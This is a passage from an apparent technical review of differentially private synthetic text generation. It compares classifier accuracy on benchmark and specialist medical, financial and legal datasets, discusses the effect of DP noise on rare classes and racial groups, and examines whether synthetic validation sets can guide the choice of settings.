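If this explanation is right, the CNN's gain should shrink as the real dataset grows, because more records make DP training less noisy. At ε = 1, the gain falls from 18.3 points on IMDB, the smallest dataset, to 5.9 on AGNews and 3.6 on Yelp, the largest. This pattern fits the explanation, though three datasets with different tasks can't prove it.

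### Earlier studies

The three groups that implemented the idea in 2022 used smaller generators. The next table compares their results with those from 2023, ordered by the number of real training texts. The synthetic scores are for the best generator in each study, and all the classifiers are BERT or a closely related model.

| Study and task | Real texts | ε | Real, no DP | Real, DP training | DP synthetic |
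|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattern and colleagues, Amazon sentiment | 3,000 | 3 | 91.2% | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| Mattern and colleagues, IMDB | 5,000 | 3 | 90.9% | 83.6% | 89.1% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, IMDB | 22,500 | 3 | 93.7% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, AGNews | 108,000 | 3 | 93.7% | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Yelp sentiment | 504,000 | 3 | 97.6% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
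| Yue and colleagues, Yelp star ratings | 1.9 million | 4 | 73.3% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Yue and colleagues, Yelp business types | 1.9 million | 4 | 77.5% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Synthetic text has its largest leads, 9.0 and 5.5 points, where there are only a few thousand real texts. With about 20,000 texts or more, the two methods are within a point of each other. An organisation that has plenty of records and wants a single pretrained classifier therefore gains little accuracy by generating synthetic text first, and would need another reason to do so, such as reuse.

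Kurakin and colleagues report 90.6% on IMDB and count it as an improvement on the 89.1% of Mattern and colleagues. I would not read much into the difference, because the set-ups were not the same. Mattern and colleagues used a random 5,000 reviews for training and another 5,000 for testing, and generated text with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. Compared with ordinary training on each group's own real data, they lost 1.8 points, while Kurakin and colleagues lost 3.1. But GPT-2's pretraining data included pages from the IMDB website, so Mattern and colleagues' score may be too high. Even when they finetuned the generator on only 25 reviews at ε = 3, the classifier reached 82.8%, and very little of that accuracy can come from those reviews.

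The table omits Putta and colleagues because there is no matching figure for DP training. Kurakin and colleagues report that Putta's method reached 86.7% on AGNews at ε = 3, compared with 89.6% for the 2023 pipeline. The real-data baselines were almost identical (93.8% and 93.7%), so the classifiers were probably similar, but Putta and colleagues generated text with a distilled version of GPT-2, which is far smaller than the 2023 pipeline's 8-billion-weight model. In the 2023 experiments on generator size, going from 1 billion to 8 billion weights raised BERT's accuracy at ε = 1 by 3.0 points with prompt tuning and by 10.8 with full finetuning. Generator size alone could explain the 2.9-point gap, so the comparison doesn't show that adding a discriminator was a mistake.

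Yue and colleagues set a harder task, having RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, predict one of five star ratings instead of one of two sentiments. They report that training on synthetic text from the largest generator worked about as well as DP training on real reviews, and better when DP training had only 100,000 of them (69.4% against 66.9% for the ratings). The second comparison favors synthetic text because the generator had learned from all 1.9 million real reviews, although the synthetic set also had only 100,000. With all the real reviews, DP training was ahead by 0.8 points on both the ratings and the paper's other task, which is roughly one standard error for a test set of 5,000.

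Their results also show that training on synthetic text can lower accuracy even without DP noise. With the smallest GPT-2 and no DP, the rating classifier scored 68.9%, 4.4 points below one trained on real data, and adding DP lowered the score by only another 2.4 points. With the largest generator, the loss without DP was 2.4 points. Kurakin and colleagues report that the drop without DP reached 25% on other benchmarks in the same study, probably Microsoft's customer feedback, since no drop on Yelp comes close. A larger ε can't recover accuracy lost this way, so an organisation that sees poor results should run the pipeline once without DP, internally, to find out whether the noise is causing them.

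### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Private finetuning is still the usual way to make DP synthetic text, and newer papers use it as a baseline for their own methods. In 2025, Tan and colleagues tested this baseline on Yelp star ratings and on OpenReview, a small set of research-paper reviews, again with RoBERTa as the classifier.

| Training data | Yelp, ε = ∞ | Yelp, ε = 4 | Yelp, ε = 1 | OpenReview, ε = ∞ | OpenReview, ε = 4 | OpenReview, ε = 1 |
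|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 76.0% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 50.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Synthetic, small GPT-2 | 71.0% | 68.2% | 67.9% | 52.1% | 41.1% | 35.1% |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 XL, full | 71.1% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 49.1% | 46.6% | 45.4% |
| Synthetic, GPT-2 XL, LoRA | 70.3% | 67.7% | 67.7% | 51.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% |

On OpenReview, DP training on the real reviews fails. The classifier scores 32.0%, which is exactly the largest class's share of the test set according to the class counts in Liu and colleagues. It almost certainly gave the same answer every time. Synthetic text from GPT-2 XL does far better at the same ε. This fits the pattern in the earlier studies, since 8,396 records are few for DP-SGD. Generator size also matters much more here than on Yelp, with a gap of 10 points between the small and the large GPT-2 at ε = 1.

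On Yelp at ε = 4, a classifier trained on synthetic text from GPT-2 XL reached 69.4% accuracy, 1.9 points above the 67.5% that Tan and colleagues got from DP training. That lead is doubtful because Yue and colleagues got 70.1% from DP training on the same task, with the same kind of classifier and the same ε, even though their classifier was worse without privacy (73.3% against 76.0%). LoRA isn't generally better than full finetuning in these results, unlike in the 2023 results.

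Tan and colleagues measured next-word prediction accuracy on PubMed medical abstracts. At ε = 1, a small model trained on GPT-2 XL's synthetic abstracts reached 36.8%, compared with 26.7% for DP training on the real ones. Without privacy, however, training on real abstracts gave 44.3% and training on synthetic ones gave 39.6%. Tan and colleagues attribute the low score of DP training to small models' vulnerability to noise, which also affected the CNN. They consider next-word prediction a harder test than classification, because a classifier can rely on which words go with which labels.

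Generators stronger than GPT-2 have improved the method. Hu and colleagues note that private finetuning was seen as a weak baseline largely because of GPT-2, and that it did much better with Gemma 3, a recent open model from Google. On OpenReview, Liu and colleagues report 55.4% for DP synthetic reviews and 57.9% for synthetic reviews generated without privacy, with Gemma 3 as both generator and classifier. Both are well above every score in the table, including the one for real reviews without privacy. But Gemma 3 is a far more capable classifier than RoBERTa, and may have been able to do much of the task before it was trained on any reviews.

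Methods that don't change the generator's weights have not matched finetuned generators on the older datasets. Amin and colleagues prompt a language model with batches of private texts and sample each token with differential privacy. They repeated the 2023 evaluation with BERT and concluded that a gap to the best finetuned generators remained, although their model was smaller (2 billion weights). *EPSVec* (2026) steers a model with 8 billion weights and reaches 86.8% on IMDB at ε = 3, while the next-best method in its comparison reaches 77.7%. The LoRA-tuned generator of 2023 reached 90.6%, but in the *EPSVec* test BERT had only 2,000 synthetic reviews to learn from, and its score when trained on real data was also lower, at 90.7% instead of 93.7%.

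Results on datasets with the same name may not be comparable, because papers use them for different tasks. "OpenReview" is a five-class task for Tan and colleagues and a two-class task in *EPSVec*, where training on real reviews gives 73.2% accuracy. "Yelp" can mean classifying reviews by two sentiments, five star ratings or ten types of business. An accuracy of 70% would be very poor for two sentiments but close to the best private result for five star ratings.

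## Does the pipeline work on specialist, small and unbalanced datasets?

Film reviews and news items are easy material for the pipeline because they are fairly short, their classes are about equally common, and language models have been trained on many similar texts. Hospital notes are longer and more technical, and the diagnosis that matters may be rare. *SynBench* audits DP generators and also measures how well they perform on data of this kind.

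The benchmark has four medical, three financial and two legal datasets, with 620 to 10,301 records each. The main results use a Llama generator with 1 billion weights, and a comparison on four of the datasets adds versions with 3 and 8 billion. ε ranges from 0.5 to 4. For each dataset the team trained three kinds of classifier on the synthetic text, with three random seeds each, and scored them on held-out real text with micro-F1:

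F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of labels the classifier assigns correctly, FP the number it assigns wrongly and FN the number it misses. Micro-F1 sums these counts over all labels, so common labels dominate the score. If every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy.

The table shows the average score of the three classifiers. "Majority" is the score for always giving the most common answer, and the synthetic text comes from the finetuned 1-billion-weight generator.

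| Dataset | Records | Average tokens | Majority | Real | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoC (cancer research sentences) | 10,301 | 37 | 9.1 | 71.1 | 48.8 | 13.5 |
| N2C2'08 (discharge summaries, obesity and related illnesses) | 620 | 1,985 | 53.2 | 82.6 | 73.3 | 51.1 |
| PsyTAR (posts on drug side effects) | 5,102 | 19 | 41.8 | 80.1 | 68.5 | 41.3 |
| MIMIC (discharge summaries, groups of diagnoses) | 4,971 | 2,726 | 52.5 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
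| DMSAFN (financial news) | 3,876 | 30 | 41.1 | 81.7 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| LC37FND (financial news) | 5,620 | 836 | 50.2 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 61.4 |
| ZSTFNS (financial tweets) | 9,543 | 25 | 65.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 | 68.9 |
| ASYLAX (refugee cases) | 7,999 | 2,326 | 51.4 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 32.5 |
| EURLEX (EU legislation) | 4,942 | 266 | 36.1 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 41.9 |

These results are far worse than those on reviews. At ε = 4, the classifiers trained on synthetic text score below the majority-class baseline on three datasets and only slightly above it on several others. On every dataset except EURLEX, adding privacy lowers scores more than replacing real text with synthetic text does.

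### One failure and one partial success

The HoC task is to identify which of ten hallmarks of cancer, if any, a sentence from a research abstract describes. BERT-large scores 71.7 when trained on the real sentences and 48.2 when trained on synthetic ones generated without DP, a drop of 23.5 points. Finetuning the generator at ε = 4 lowers the score by a further 36.6 points to 11.6, which is 2.5 points above always guessing the most common class. The score stays between 9.7 and 13.0 across all four values of ε, so the DP synthetic sentences are practically useless for this task.

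Without DP, a different generator can avoid much of the drop in score caused by training on synthetic text. With OLMo-2, another model of about 1 billion weights, as the generator, BERT-large reached 65.3 without DP. Under DP it scored only 25.0 to 27.6, even though more than half of the HoC training sentences were in OLMo-2's pretraining data. On PsyTAR, OLMo-2 was the better generator without DP but much the worse one with it. A hospital therefore can't choose its generator by non-private scores alone.

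The results on MIMIC are more encouraging. BiomedBERT scores 76.3 on real discharge summaries, 70.7 on synthetic ones without DP and 63.5 at ε = 4. Synthesis lowers the score by 5.6 points and privacy lowers it by another 7.2. At ε = 4, the classifier still beats the majority guess by 11 points, almost half the margin it achieves with real data. At ε = 0.5, it scores 52.2, which is no better than the majority guess.

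MIMIC's better result is surprising because it has half as many records as HoC and its texts are over 70 times as long. The labels probably explain more of the difference than size or length does. MIMIC's labels are broad groups of diagnoses, several of which must apply to a large share of hospital patients, and a long summary contains many clues to each. In HoC, a single sentence has to express one specific idea, and each hallmark is uncommon.

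### Larger budgets and larger generators

Contrary to expectation, a larger ε often doesn't produce better text. On EURLEX the three classifiers average 50.1 at ε = 0.5 and 41.9 at ε = 4. *SynBench* suggests that the generators may not be using the extra budget. On AGNews, Kurakin and colleagues' full finetuning also gained little from a larger ε, probably because the training settings were badly chosen. Careful tuning might raise the scores here too, so the table is better evidence of how ready-made pipelines perform than of what the method can achieve.

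Larger generators help reliably only without DP. On PsyTAR the 8-billion-parameter model is best at every ε, but on ASYLAX the smallest model is best, scoring 46.8 at ε = 4 against 29.6 for the largest. Kurakin and colleagues saw clear gains from the same increase in size, but they had at least 22,500 training texts.

Such results can look better than they are if they aren't compared with always guessing the majority class. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) tested two generation methods on five of these datasets. It found that under DP the classifiers kept about 50% of real-data performance, less than the 54% kept by always guessing the majority class on the same datasets.

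*SynBench* doesn't report utility scores for a classifier trained with DP on the real records. A hospital with 5,000 notes therefore can't tell from the paper's scores whether it would do better to train its classifier that way and release no text.

### Three rival methods

The benchmark also tests three other ways of generating private text.

AUG-PE is the text version of a method called Private Evolution. An unmodified language model generates texts, and the private records are used to vote on them, with noise added to the votes. The model then writes variations on the winners, and the cycle repeats.

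A text diffusion model learns to remove, step by step, random noise that has been progressively added to the word representations of its training texts. To generate new text, it starts from pure noise and refines the whole text at once. *SynBench* trains its diffusion model on the private records with DP-SGD.

EPSVec steers a model with a single vector, without changing its weights. It takes the differences between the model's internal states on private texts and on texts the model generated, clips each difference to a maximum length C, averages them and adds noise. It then adds this noisy vector to the model's internal state at every token the model generates.

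The noise in the vector shrinks as the class grows. According to *EPSVec*, a class with n records needs noise with a standard deviation of at least

σ = (2C/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

in each entry of the vector. Take C = 1, ε = 1, δ = 1/100,000 and a vector with 2,048 entries. With 5,000 records, the noise has a total length of about 0.09, and the average difference can be at most 1 long. With 50 records, the noise is almost 9 long and drowns the signal. The paper reports its largest gains in text similarity when private data is scarce, but this arithmetic limits how scarce the data in any one class can be.

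These are the average scores of the three classifiers at ε = 4:

| Dataset | Majority | DP finetuning | AUG-PE | Diffusion | EPSVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoC | 9.1 | 13.5 | 7.9 | 22.0 | 25.1 |
| N2C2'08 | 53.2 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 65.4 | 13.7 |
| PsyTAR | 41.8 | 41.3 | 58.7 | 23.3 | 47.9 |
| MIMIC | 52.5 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 48.2 | 57.8 |
| DMSAFN | 41.1 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 65.4 |
| LC37FND | 50.2 | 61.4 | 47.8 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
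| ZSTFNS | 65.6 | 68.9 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| ASYLAX | 51.4 | 32.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 27.7 |
| EURLEX | 36.1 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 38.7 | 31.0 |

No method scores highest on every dataset. AUG-PE scores highest on four, but on one of these, ASYLAX, it still does worse than always guessing the majority class. It adds little noise but can only select from text the model can already generate, and on HoC it averages 12.8 even without DP. DP finetuning learns a good deal from the private records, but noise reduces how much it learns.

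The diffusion model's lead on N2C2'08 is suspect because its score is higher at ε = 4 than without DP (60.2), which would be strange if the classifiers were learning from the content of the notes. They may have learned mainly which illnesses are common. If 70% of patients have high blood pressure, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 82% for that label. On other datasets the diffusion model is unstable, and on four it produced only empty or random strings at the strictest settings.

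In *Private Synthetic Text Generation with Diffusion Models*, Ochs and Habernal (2024) hoped that diffusion models, which are built to remove noise, would tolerate the noise of DP-SGD. They tested three on spam emails, mental-health posts, app reviews and drug reviews. Under DP, one of the three often repeated a single word, and it produced no text for the mental-health posts. On spam at ε = 3, classifiers trained on text from the best ordinary language model reached 78% accuracy, compared with 63% for the best diffusion model. On the app and drug reviews, every method gave accuracy close to the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. This may be partly because their synthetic sets had only 1,000 texts each. Ochs and Habernal also point out that diffusion models had mostly been shown to work on single sentences, whereas the spam emails averaged 264 words.

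EPSVec's score of 13.7 on N2C2'08 has a more specific cause. The method needs a separate vector for each combination of labels, and 16 illnesses allow 65,536 combinations among at most 620 patients. *SynBench* therefore steered by only the three most common illnesses. It filled in the other 13 by shuffling the real patients' diagnosis lists among the synthetic notes, so those labels relate to a note's text only through the three used for steering. The lists are also exact copies of real ones, and the privacy budget doesn't cover them because it goes entirely to the vectors and the example texts in the prompt.

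*Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (Pang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer diffusion method that avoids training on private text. The method summarises the private texts in each class as a few noisy cluster centres. A public diffusion model then drafts many candidates at each step, keeps the one closest to a centre, and rewrites the words that contribute least to the match. The paper reports better downstream scores than Private Evolution and DP finetuning on two datasets. It is unclear whether these gains carry over to specialist text, because the method depends on how well a public model can write such text.

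### Common and rare diagnoses

SynBench's datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison in *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. They finetuned a generator with 1.3 billion weights on notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, and trained classifiers to assign the 3, 5 or 10 most frequent diagnosis codes. The table gives micro-F1 followed by macro-F1, which averages each code's F1 score, so rare codes count as much as common ones.

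| Codes | Real | Synthetic, no DP | Synthetic, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89 / 90 | 87 / 87 | 85 / 85 |
| 5 | 77 / 75 | 75 / 73 | 68 / 60 |
| 10 | 70 / 67 | 66 / 61 | 54 / 40 |

With three codes, the synthetic notes are nearly as good as the real ones. With ten, the classifier loses 16 points of micro-F1 and 27 of macro-F1, even though the generator had more notes to learn from (44,215 instead of 31,317). The larger drop in macro-F1 means that the loss is mostly on the less common codes, so an evaluation that reports only micro-F1 would miss much of it. Even these less common codes are among the ten most frequent of over 5,000 in the collection.

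Ramesh and colleagues also used a county's child protection notes, which have never been public. The task was to assign each note to one of five types of contact. F1 was 86 with real notes, 80 with synthetic notes without DP, 69 at ε = 8 and 65 at ε = 4. The generator had 89,327 notes to learn from, so a lack of data can't fully explain the drop. After reading the data, the team judged that the link between a note's wording and its official type is often subtle. The noise added for DP probably hides subtle links before obvious ones.

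Names from the real notes still appeared in the synthetic ones. The team counted 4,970 distinct short phrases around real names and organisations that reappeared without DP, and 1,555 at ε = 8. They treat these as leakage, and some may be, since the guarantee covers a single note and a family can appear in dozens. But many people share a name, and the study includes no count from a generator that never saw the notes, so we can't tell how many of the phrases reappeared by coincidence.

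### Why rare cases suffer most

DP-SGD limits what any one record can contribute, so a pattern has to appear in enough records to stand out from the noise. The accounting formula for DP-SGD gives a rough idea of how many. With large batches, the noise in any one direction of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of about C·√T/(N·μ), where N is the number of records, T the number of updates and μ the total leakage. A class with m records can move the averaged gradient by at most C·m/N. Dividing the second by the first gives

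signal / noise ≤ m · μ / √T

How a class's strongest possible pull compares with the noise depends on the number of records in the class, not on the size of the whole dataset. For the IMDB example at ε = 1, with μ = 0.295 and T = 220, a class needs about 50 records before that pull equals the noise in a single update. The noise partly averages out over the run, but no real class reaches the maximum pull, because its records' gradients point in different directions and most of each gradient concerns ordinary language. If only a tenth of each gradient concerns what is special about the class, the number rises to about 500. An illness that affects 5% of the patients in N2C2'08 has at most 31 records.

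Clipping adds to the problem by shrinking large gradients the most. With a clipping length of 1, a routine note that the model already predicts well might have its gradient cut from length 2 to 1, while a note about an unusual disease might have its gradient cut from 10 to 1. The two notes then have equal influence on the generator, even though it has more to learn from the second.

In a small dataset, even the common classes are harder to learn. At the same ε and number of updates, the lowest achievable noise is 36 times as high with 620 records as with IMDB's 22,500. The hospital can reduce the noise by training for fewer updates, but then the generator has less time to learn.

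### Racial groups

The same mechanism can affect groups of people. Ramesh and colleagues compared how often the ten-code classifier finds a true diagnosis in patients of different racial and ethnic groups. When the classifier was trained on real notes, the largest gap between two groups was 20 percentage points. The gap widened to 23 points with synthetic notes generated without DP, and to 30 points with synthetic notes generated at ε = 8. The gap between women and men stayed at 4 points or less throughout.

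The gap grew even though the team had asked for a realistic mix of patients by including ethnicity and sex in the generator's prefix. Getting the proportions right doesn't ensure that the notes for a small group are as accurate as those for a large one. Factors other than noise may also widen the gap. When the team had a larger model, with 7 billion weights, write notes from real examples in its prompt, without finetuning or DP, those notes led to a gap of 29 points. The comparison with and without DP covers one hospital and one finetuned model, and such gaps are hard to measure precisely when groups are small, but given how DP-SGD works, we would expect it to widen the gap. A hospital that checks only the overall score would not notice the change.

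### Long documents

Ramesh and colleagues trained their generator on at most 1,024 tokens of each note. At that limit, an average-length discharge summary in SynBench's MIMIC data would lose more than 60% of its text. Longer limits take more memory, and clipping holds the gradient of a 2,700-token note to the same maximum norm as a tweet's, so each detail in the note has less influence.

Long texts also have to stay consistent, which classification hardly tests. Ramesh and colleagues therefore trained models to identify which words in a note refer to the same person or thing. Using automatic annotations throughout, F1 on the medical notes was 55 with real training text, 44 with synthetic text without DP and 44 with synthetic text at ε = 8. Almost all of the loss here comes from synthesis, so a larger privacy budget would not recover it.

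One remedy is to generate long notes section by section. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) presents Term2Note, which divides each discharge note into up to six sections, such as test results or medications. A generator with about 1 billion weights, finetuned under DP on 122,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, writes each section from a list of medical terms and the preceding sections. The system produces several versions of a note and keeps the one to which a public clinical language model assigns the highest probability. The paper reports that, at ε between 2 and 8, classifiers trained on the synthetic notes perform nearly as well as those trained on real ones, and that the notes are clearly better than those from ordinary DP finetuning. The test set has only 204 notes, so a difference of a few points could be due to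 chance.

The term lists make generation easier, but they come from real patients. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the notes contain a medical term that occurs in no other note. In the sections on medication and clinical course, over 96% of notes have a unique combination of terms. Term2Note can add DP noise to the lists before using them, but this step is optional. Without the noise, each synthetic note follows one real patient's list, and the DP guarantee from finetuning does not protect that patient. With the noise, the stated ε is the larger of the two steps' values, because the lists and the finetuning text come from different notes. This ε applies to single notes. If a patient has a note in each group, both steps use that patient's data and the two privacy losses add up.

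## Can a synthetic validation set replace a real one?

The university makes every decision about its classifier with the synthetic validation set, while the hospital tunes the generator on real notes. A synthetic validation set is often good enough for comparing settings such as learning rates. It is a weaker guide to when to stop training, and its score is not a safe estimate of the finished model's accuracy on real text.

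### Two samples from one generator

The synthetic training and validation sets are independent samples, but the same model generated both. Suppose it opens a third of its negative reviews with "I really wanted to like this film", which real reviewers seldom write. A classifier that relies on this sentence gains accuracy on the synthetic validation set but almost none on real reviews. A larger synthetic validation set doesn't help, because the sentence is just as common in it.

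Some simple algebra shows why the comparison of settings can survive this. Let R(f) be the accuracy of classifier f on real texts, and S(f) its accuracy on a very large synthetic validation set. We can write

S(f) = R(f) + b + e(f)

where b is an error that all the classifiers share, perhaps because synthetic reviews are easier, and e(f) is the error specific to f, which is at most η in either direction. Let s be the classifier with the best synthetic score and r the one with the best real accuracy. Then

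R(r) − R(s) = S(r) − S(s) + e(s) − e(r) ≤ 2η

because S(r) can't be higher than S(s). The shared error b has dropped out. If synthetic reviews raise every score by 8 points, the university still picks the right classifier, but its estimate of the accuracy is 8 points too high. The choice goes wrong only when some classifiers profit more from the generator's habits than others do.

*RankJudge* (2026) gives a clear example of this uneven benefit. It is a generated benchmark that ranks 21 language models as judges of conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it wrote the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them. The same change moved Opus from eleventh to third. The other models' ranks changed little.

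The shared error can be large, and its size is hard to predict. Van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023) trained a small neural network on synthetic tables made without DP in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*. Its average score across five datasets was 0.841 on synthetic test data and 0.738 on real data. On one artificial dataset the scores were 0.82 and 0.51, so a classifier that was practically guessing looked quite good. On census data the two scores agreed almost exactly, and on Covid-19 records the synthetic score was 0.08 too low. The university therefore can't correct its estimate by subtracting a fixed amount.

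Van Breugel and colleagues found the worst overestimates when the generator had overfitted its training data. DP limits how closely a generator can fit any single record, so this problem should be milder for DP text. Errors from noise and pretraining remain, and both synthetic sets contain them.

### The IMDB experiment

Kurakin and colleagues tested directly whether DP text can be used to compare settings. They trained BERT and the CNN on synthetic IMDB reviews with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. For each combination they recorded accuracy on synthetic validation reviews and on real test reviews, then compared the two rankings using three measures.

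Spearman's correlation uses the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of setting i. With n settings and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of settings. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, it is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, although only the top matters for choosing a setting. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives the top more weight:

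RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · A_d

Here A_d is the share of the first d settings that the two rankings have in common, the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and p is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top ranks. Kurakin and colleagues chose p so that the top quarter of the ranking gets 85% of the weight.

The table's last column gives the average accuracy on real test data for the quarter of settings with the best validation scores. The rows marked "real" use real reviews for both training and validation.

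| Classifier and training data | ε | Spearman | Kendall | RBO | Top quarter, real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, real | ∞ | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 93.55% |
| BERT, LoRA | 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 90.00% |
| BERT, LoRA | 3 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 90.50% |
| BERT, LoRA | 10 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 91.18% |
| BERT, full finetuning | 1 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 79.27% |
| CNN, real | ∞ | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 90.00% |
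| CNN, LoRA | 1 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 88.00% |
| CNN, LoRA | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 87.45% |
| CNN, LoRA | 10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 87.82% |
| CNN, full finetuning | 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 64.00% |

A high ranking correlation does not show that a synthetic dataset is good. The paper highlights a correlation of up to 87%, even at ε = 1, which is the Spearman figure for the CNN with LoRA data. But the CNN has the same figure with the fully finetuned data, where its best settings averaged only 64% on real reviews. BERT's correlation is higher with the poor fully finetuned data (0.94) than with the much better LoRA data (0.86).

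For BERT with LoRA data, the two rankings hardly agree at the top, with a rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.23 to 0.30, compared with 0.56 for real validation data. If Kurakin and colleagues set the weights by the standard formula, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.25, so BERT's result is close to chance. The CNN's RBO is much higher, at 0.69 to 0.92.

I think BERT's low RBO looks worse than it is, though. The printed averages and standard deviations are consistent with a top quarter of 11 settings whose accuracies were rounded to whole percentages. At ε = 1 the standard deviation is zero, so all 11 settings scored 90% on real reviews, and the university could have picked any of them and lost less than a point. The ranking of settings this close is mostly luck. Real validation data has the same problem. An accuracy of 93.5% measured on IMDB's 2,500 real validation reviews has a standard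 error of about half a point, which is as large as the differences between the best settings. A large enough synthetic validation set would remove this sampling error, but not the generator's bias.

The choice matters more for the CNN with fully finetuned data, where real accuracy within the top quarter has a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3.9 points, depending on ε. Kurakin and colleagues don't report the best real accuracy among the settings they tried, so we can't work out how much accuracy they lost by using the synthetic validation set in any of these cases.

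### Why rank correlation flatters

The experiment used learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.1. At the low end BERT barely learns, and at the high end training is likely to fail. Any validation set can detect such failures, and each one it detects raises the correlation.

Suppose a grid has seven learning rates and seven weight decays, and only three of the learning rates work, so 21 settings work and 28 fail. A validation set that separates these two groups but orders the settings within each group at random has an expected Spearman correlation of 0.735 with the true ranking. That is within the range Kurakin and colleagues report for BERT with LoRA data, even though this validation set provides no information about which working setting is best.

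A smaller invented example shows what the university can lose.

| Setting | Synthetic validation accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| B | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| C | 92.0% | 87.0% |
| D | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| E | 51.0% | 50.0% |

The rankings differ only in the order of A and B. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Nine of the ten pairs agree, so Kendall's is 0.8. But the university picks A and gets 88.0%, when B would have given it 90.5%. That 2.5-point loss means about a quarter more mistakes.

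Leaving out the two very poor settings, D and E, lowers Spearman's correlation to 0.5 and Kendall's to 0.33 but doesn't change the choice or the loss. If A's real accuracy were 90.4%, the loss would shrink to 0.1 points, but all the rank measures would stay the same.

Anyone who tests a synthetic validation set should therefore report this loss, which researchers often call regret:

loss = R(best setting) − R(chosen setting)

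The hospital has to calculate the loss, because the calculation requires real texts. It should also report how many texts it used. With 2,500 test notes and 90% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a measured loss of 0.3 points may well be due to chance.

Two papers already report this loss. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) measures how much worse a private generator of tables performs when its settings are chosen on stand-in data instead of the private data. *Synthics* (2026) reports both rank correlation and regret for 20 settings of a model that predicts numbers from artificial physics-like datasets. Settings chosen on these datasets ranked sixth on average on real equations, but lost only 0.007 in R², the share of variance that the model explains. Datasets built from random formulas led to the tenth-best setting on average, with a loss of 0.009. Only pure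 noise led to a large loss, of 0.160. Even a mediocre ranking leads to little loss when many settings perform about equally well.

### Comparing different kinds of model

Choosing between types of classifier is riskier than choosing a learning rate, because some types can copy the generator's errors more closely than others. On prostate cancer records, van Breugel and colleagues compared seven classifiers, all trained on synthetic data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had the highest average AUC on synthetic test data, at 0.885. On real data it came fourth with 0.838, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, came first with 0.869. Choosing XGBoost for its synthetic score would therefore reduce AUC on real data by 0.031. Results varied a lot between the 20 runs, so the exact order is uncertain, but a plausible explanation is that XGBoost is flexible enough to learn the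 generator's errors, which also appear in the synthetic test set.

A related problem arises if the hospital wants to use the university's findings for a model that it will train on real notes. The best classifier on synthetic data should then also be the best on real data. Hansen, van der Schaar and colleagues (2023), in *Reimagining Synthetic Tabular Data Generation through Data-Centric AI*, trained eight types of classifier on real tables and on synthetic ones, and tested all of them on real records. Across five generators, the Spearman correlation between the classifiers' rankings under the two kinds of training data was only 0.16 to 0.52. One likely reason these figures are lower than those on IMDB is that all eight types are reasonable choices, with few obvious failures to raise the correlation. The generator with the lowest correlation had the best score for statistical similarity to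 the real data.

A synthetic test can rank models differently from a real one, even when none of the models trained on synthetic data. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared results on real and synthetic drone images. Four systems for spotting debris on roads all scored lower on the synthetic images, but the same system came first. Four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians all scored higher on the synthetic images, but a different detector came first, and three of the six pairwise comparisons reversed. The second test has no error bars, so some of those reversals may be due to chance.

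Results for search engines are somewhat more reassuring. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) found that systems scored higher on queries written by language models than on real ones, and higher still when GPT-4 judged the results. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores, although GPT-4's judgments slightly favoured systems built on GPT models. An earlier study, *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), also found inflated scores but no clear favouritism.

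Coarse choices are probably the safest ones to make with synthetic data. *DP-SelFT* (2026) uses DP synthetic data only to decide which layers of a language model to finetune, and reports that flaws in the data harm this decision much less than they harm training on the same data.

### When to stop training

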